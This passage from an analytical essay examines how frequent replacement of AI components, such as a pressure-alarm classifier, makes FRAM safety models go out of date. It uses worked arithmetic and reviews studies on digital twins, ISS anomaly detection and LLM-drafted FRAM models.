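Slater (2025), in *Modelling Contemporary Complex Systems*, argues that FRAM handles replacements well because a function states what has to happen, and different people or technologies can perform it over time. He proposes using a FRAM model as a digital twin, a running model that receives data from the real system. He expects it to remain meaningful "under reconfiguration, substitution, and surprise", but reports no test of this. He is right that the diagram keeps its meaning, since "to raise the alarm" kept its hexagon when the classifier replaced the fixed threshold. However, the entries behind the diagram can still become false.

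### What goes out of date

The variability entries go out of date at every replacement. Suppose the analyst runs the new version on the same 200 recorded occasions as the old one, with these invented results:

| Alarm sounds | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 minutes | 188 | 195 |
| After 5 minutes | 10 | 3 |
| Never | 2 | 2 |

The new version has fewer late alarms, but it may not be safer, because the table does not show how many of them coincide with a hurried inspection. Suppose the technician hurries on 20 percent of occasions. If the old version's late alarms were unrelated to how busy she was, about two of the ten would have coincided with a hurried inspection. If the new version is late only on busy nights, all three of its late alarms will. The vent would then open more often, even though late alarms were rarer. To check, the analyst has to compare the dates of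 the late alarms with the rota and the call log.

The technician's entry may also be wrong now, even though nobody replaced her. She may have noticed that the old version of the alarm was slow whenever the feed to the vessel changed, and set out early on those nights. That habit may no longer help. The analyst has to ask her again, preferably after she has had a few weeks to get used to the new alarm.

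A replacement can also change the couplings. If the new version also uses past inspection findings to score the pressure readings, the model needs a ninth coupling, from "to inspect the valve" back to "to raise the alarm". An incomplete finding on one night can then delay the alarm on a later night. Nothing in the control room would look different, so the analyst would learn of the change only from the supplier or from a deliberate test.

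A coupling can stay in place but stop working properly. Suppose management set the old version to sound the alarm at a score of 0.8. If the new version gives lower scores to the same readings, the alarm will sound later under the same rule. This is a smaller-scale version of the model-swap pattern from the coding agent study.

The list of functions changes if the new version does a different job. For example, the program might shut the valve itself when its score is very high. The operator would then shut the valve only on some nights, and somebody would have to check that the program had shut it and reopen it after a mistake. The analyst would need new functions and new interviews, so she would almost have to start over.

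### Replacing an ordinary instrument

Plants replace conventional parts too, but usually under formal change control. An engineer lists what differs, colleagues review and test the replacement, and somebody approves it before installation. A new pressure gauge comes with a data sheet that gives its range, accuracy and response time. If the new gauge responds half a minute more slowly, the analyst can change one entry and calculate that the usual night now takes fifteen and a half minutes instead of fifteen.

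She can't do this for the classifier, because no data sheet lists when it will be late. Change control would still help, because it would require her to measure each new version before the plant relied on it. The plant could keep the old version running until she had finished, so her model would always describe the version in use, but each improvement would arrive some weeks late.

This works only if the plant decides when to switch, which it can do if it holds its own copy of the classifier. If the classifier runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may set the date.

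### How long AI models last

Some AI models stay in service for only a few months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and is due to withdraw it from ChatGPT in October. That is 22 to 30 weeks, depending on the exact days, and the calculations below use 25. This figure comes from one model in one product and is not an average. A developer may keep a model available to business customers after withdrawing it from a consumer service, and a plant that holds its own copy could use it for years.

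A FRAM study can easily take half as long. The neurosurgery team's 320 person-hours would take one analyst 12 weeks at about 27 hours a week.

Suppose a component is replaced every U weeks, and each time the analyst starts a new FRAM analysis that takes T weeks. The model is out of date for the first T weeks after each replacement, so it is current for a share 1 − T/U of the time, or never if T is at least as long as U. If the analysis takes 12 weeks and the component is replaced every 25, the model is current 52 percent of the time.

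If the analyst redoes only the variability entries, T is much shorter. An invented but plausible figure is three weeks, made up of one week to run the records and match them to the rota and two weeks to talk to the staff again.

| Weeks between replacements | Full study (12 weeks) | Variability entries only (3 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8% | 77% |
| 25 | 52% | 88% |
| 52 | 77% | 94% |
| 104 | 88% | 97% |

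In practice she will need a mixture. If one replacement in four changes the functions or couplings and needs a full study, the average delay is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 12 = 5.25 weeks. The share at 25 weeks is then 79 percent.

Getting access to the new version four weeks before the switch would also raise the share for a full study from 52 to 68 percent.

Keeping the model current is much harder with several AI components. If the plant has two, each replaced every 25 weeks and evenly staggered, something changes every 12.5 weeks. An analyst who starts a full 12-week study after each change would have a current model 4 percent of the time. With three-week updates, the model would be current 76 percent of the time.

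These percentages probably overstate the protection, because the weeks without a current model come just after each replacement, when staff know the new version least and the plant has the least experience of when it goes wrong. The percentages can also obscure a long gap if releases are irregular. If one version lasts 10 weeks and the next 40, the analyst has to abandon her first study, and the model is out of date for 22 weeks in a row. Yet it is current for 56 percent of the 50 weeks, slightly more than with regular releases.

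### Updating the entries

Grabbe and Du's FRAMalyse program stores each function's variability in a table, as percentages for timing and precision. An analyst could replace the classifier's row and rerun the calculations without redrawing the model.

Using preset probabilities would be quicker but riskier. *An "Intelligent" FMV, (FRAM Model Visualiser) for Estimating Probabilities of Outcomes* (Slater and Hill, 2025) describes a feature that fills in a function's probabilities once the analyst has chosen whether a human, an organisation, technology or AI performs it. The AI category also covers ordinary software, so the old classifier, the new one and the fixed threshold (if a program applies it) would all get the same figures, although the plant needs to know how they differ. The analyst would have to replace the presets with her own measurements.

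Slater and Hill demonstrate the feature on a simplified chain of four safety barriers. The example shows how probabilities pass through a model, but not whether the presets fit any real component. The feature also requires a test version of the Visualiser, and according to a notice on the method's website, the developers planned to end general access to that version from June 2025.

### Live data

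Slater's digital twin would reduce the delay further, because the model would take in data while the plant was running. He says the Visualiser and the Interpreter can already update a model from live feeds, but Grabbe and Du find that FRAM tools still lack a comprehensive way to display real-time data.

At the alarm plant, a live feed could record when the pressure crossed the limit, when the alarm sounded and when the valve closed. It could also reveal some changes to the couplings. If the log showed the valve closing before the technician reported anything, the analyst would know that something other than her finding could now close it. The feed would miss skipped handwheel tests, because nobody logs them.

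The closest thing to a trial comes from the International Space Station. In *Towards Explainable Anomaly Detection in Safety-critical Systems*, Iino, Nomoto and colleagues (2024) wanted to give flight controllers earlier warning of faults in the cooling system of the station's Japanese module. They built a FRAM model from technical documents and interviews, and used it to choose which of the station's many measurements to watch. They then trained a program on those measurements, taken during normal running, to predict the temperature of a pump's inverter, which converts the pump's power supply. A large gap between the predicted and actual temperature would signal trouble.

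They tested this on records of a pump that failed on 26 March 2012. They trained the program on data from November to January, then ran it on hourly readings from the weeks that followed.

| Period | Hourly readings | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 1 March | 680 | 2 |
| 1 March until the failure | 595 | 128 |

The alert rate rose from 0.3 to 21.5 percent, and the researchers say symptoms appeared two to three weeks before the pump failed. The FRAM model seems to have helped by leading them to humidity and cabin temperature, which pointed to condensation in the inverter.

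This evidence is still thin. The researchers studied one failure whose outcome they already knew, and they chose the inverter because specialists had identified it as the probable cause. They tried four sets of measurements and selected one partly because its warning came early. They did not compare the result with what the specialists would have chosen without FRAM.

The trial also provides little evidence about keeping a FRAM model current. The researchers fed the data into the prediction program and left the FRAM model as they had drawn it. The program would also go out of date. It learned what was normal from 12 weeks of records, so if the pump had been replaced every 25 weeks and each new pump had behaved differently, collecting new records alone would have taken nearly half of each pump's life. A shorter record might be enough, but the researchers did not set out to find the minimum.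 They also describe building a FRAM model as time-consuming and its subjectivity as almost impossible to eliminate.

Another tool, DynaFRAM, records how variability changes over time. Salehi, Smith and colleagues built it because existing tools could not do this, and they describe it in *A dynamic version of the FRAM for capturing variability in complex operations* (2021). An analyst at the plant might use it to compare alarm times in January and July. It is designed for variation in functions that she has already drawn, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether it helps after a component is replaced.

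### Indicators that call for a review

Instead of keeping a live model, a plant could track a few figures, such as the share of late alarms or the time the technician takes to report, and use them to decide when to review the model. Published evidence that such triggers keep a FRAM model current also seems to be lacking, and simple arithmetic shows why they may be slow to signal a change.

Suppose the pressure crosses the limit four times a week, which gives 100 alarms in 25 weeks. The old version was late 5 percent of the time, and the plant will review the model if 10 or more of those 100 alarms are late. If nothing has changed, this happens about 3 percent of the time, so there are few needless reviews. But if the new version is late twice as often, the plant has only a 55 percent chance of reaching 10 late alarms, and the next version is due by the end of the 25 weeks.

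The replacement itself is a better trigger because the plant doesn't have to wait for something to go wrong. Running the new version on old records gives 200 results in an afternoon, instead of 100 in half a year. The indicators are still useful for what the records cannot show, such as the technician taking longer to report because she no longer trusts the alarm. This requires the supplier to announce every change, including small ones it may not regard as a new version.

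### First drafts by language models

Language models could shorten the drafting of initial system models, which until now has taken painstaking manual work, according to Slater (2025) in *How System Analysts Can Utilise LLM's to Generate Initial System Models*.

In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025) asked Google Bard to model how an English hospital arranges an emergency CT scan, a detailed X-ray image. Bard listed eight functions, but none that moved the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. The researchers noticed the omission because one of them knew the process. Bard then added three functions for requesting a transfer, assigning a porter and transporting the patient.

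Many aspects in the model were unconnected. The researchers told Bard to connect them all, and it added background functions but left a considerable number unconnected. Its account of variability was mostly about mistakes and people not following guidelines. It did not bring out the choice a radiologist makes between assessing new requests and finishing reports on earlier scans, which is the kind of adjustment FRAM is meant to find. Bard did better when the researchers told it to criticise the model as an experienced radiographer would. It then mentioned staff shortages and the many factors staff have to balance when deciding which scan comes first.

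In a second case, the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, to model aircraft ground movements at an airport, a subject they knew less well. It produced 14 functions, with fewer organisational and background functions than Bard had given. They conclude that a language model will inevitably leave gaps, and that analysts who don't know the work may not notice them.

The researchers describe the exercise as exploratory and did not measure accuracy or time saved. Two of the three declared a professional interest in FRAM. One runs a company that sells training in it, and the other works with a group that supports its users. Much stronger language models have appeared since and may leave fewer gaps, but someone would have to test that. Google had also changed the model behind Bard and renamed it Gemini before the paper came out, so the version the researchers tested had already been replaced.

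Even a perfect draft from a language model would keep the FRAM model current for only modestly more of the time. If drafting takes two of the 12 weeks and a language model does it in an hour, the share of time the FRAM model is current rises from 52 to about 60 percent when the component is replaced every 25 weeks. The functions and couplings that the language model drafts are also the parts most likely to survive a replacement. The measurements and conversations with staff go out of date sooner.

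### Which criticisms get worse

Frequent replacement harms validation most. FRAM models lose accuracy under new conditions, as the overtaking model did, and every replacement creates new conditions. An experiment on how people react to one version may finish only shortly before that version is replaced. Tests of the classifier alone are less affected, because the plant can repeat them on the old records with little effort.

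The scale problem gets worse because the work has to be repeated. Repeating a 320-hour study with a 64-function model every 25 weeks takes about 670 hours a year, more than a third of one person's working time.

Subjectivity becomes a bigger problem when different people update the model. Suppose Ana builds the plant's first model and Ben revises it after the replacement. If Ben rates the inspection as more variable than Ana did, managers cannot tell whether the new alarm has changed the technician's habits or Ben has asked better questions. Ben could partly solve this by first rating the inspection as it was before the replacement, using Ana's notes and the same records.

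The stopping rule needs only a small addition. If a replaceable component performs a function that the analyst assumes to be stable, she can write an expiry condition beside that function, such as "valid for version 3 of the classifier".

### What remains of a one-off study

A study can still be useful after a component is replaced, even if nobody updates it, because much of what it found concerns people and equipment that have not changed. The handwheel is still stiff, the technician still skips the test on busy nights, and the long key still hangs somewhere else.

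Some of its recommendations stay valid longer than others as the classifier changes. With the key far away, a hurried inspection and the operator's detour take 6 + 11 = 17 minutes, so the alarm has to sound before minute 3. With the key beside the valve, the slowest case is a full inspection, at 8 + 5 = 13 minutes, so the alarm only has to sound before minute 7. Moving the key gains four minutes with any version of the classifier, although it won't help on nights when the alarm never sounds. But the advice to start inspections on a provisional alarm depends on how early and how reliably the classifier gives a first sign of trouble, so the analyst would have to check it again for every version.

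She can therefore keep a one-off study useful for longer by noting which entries each recommendation relies on. The plant can also use the calculation for the key to test the next version before it goes into service. The alarm should sound within seven minutes on every recorded occasion.
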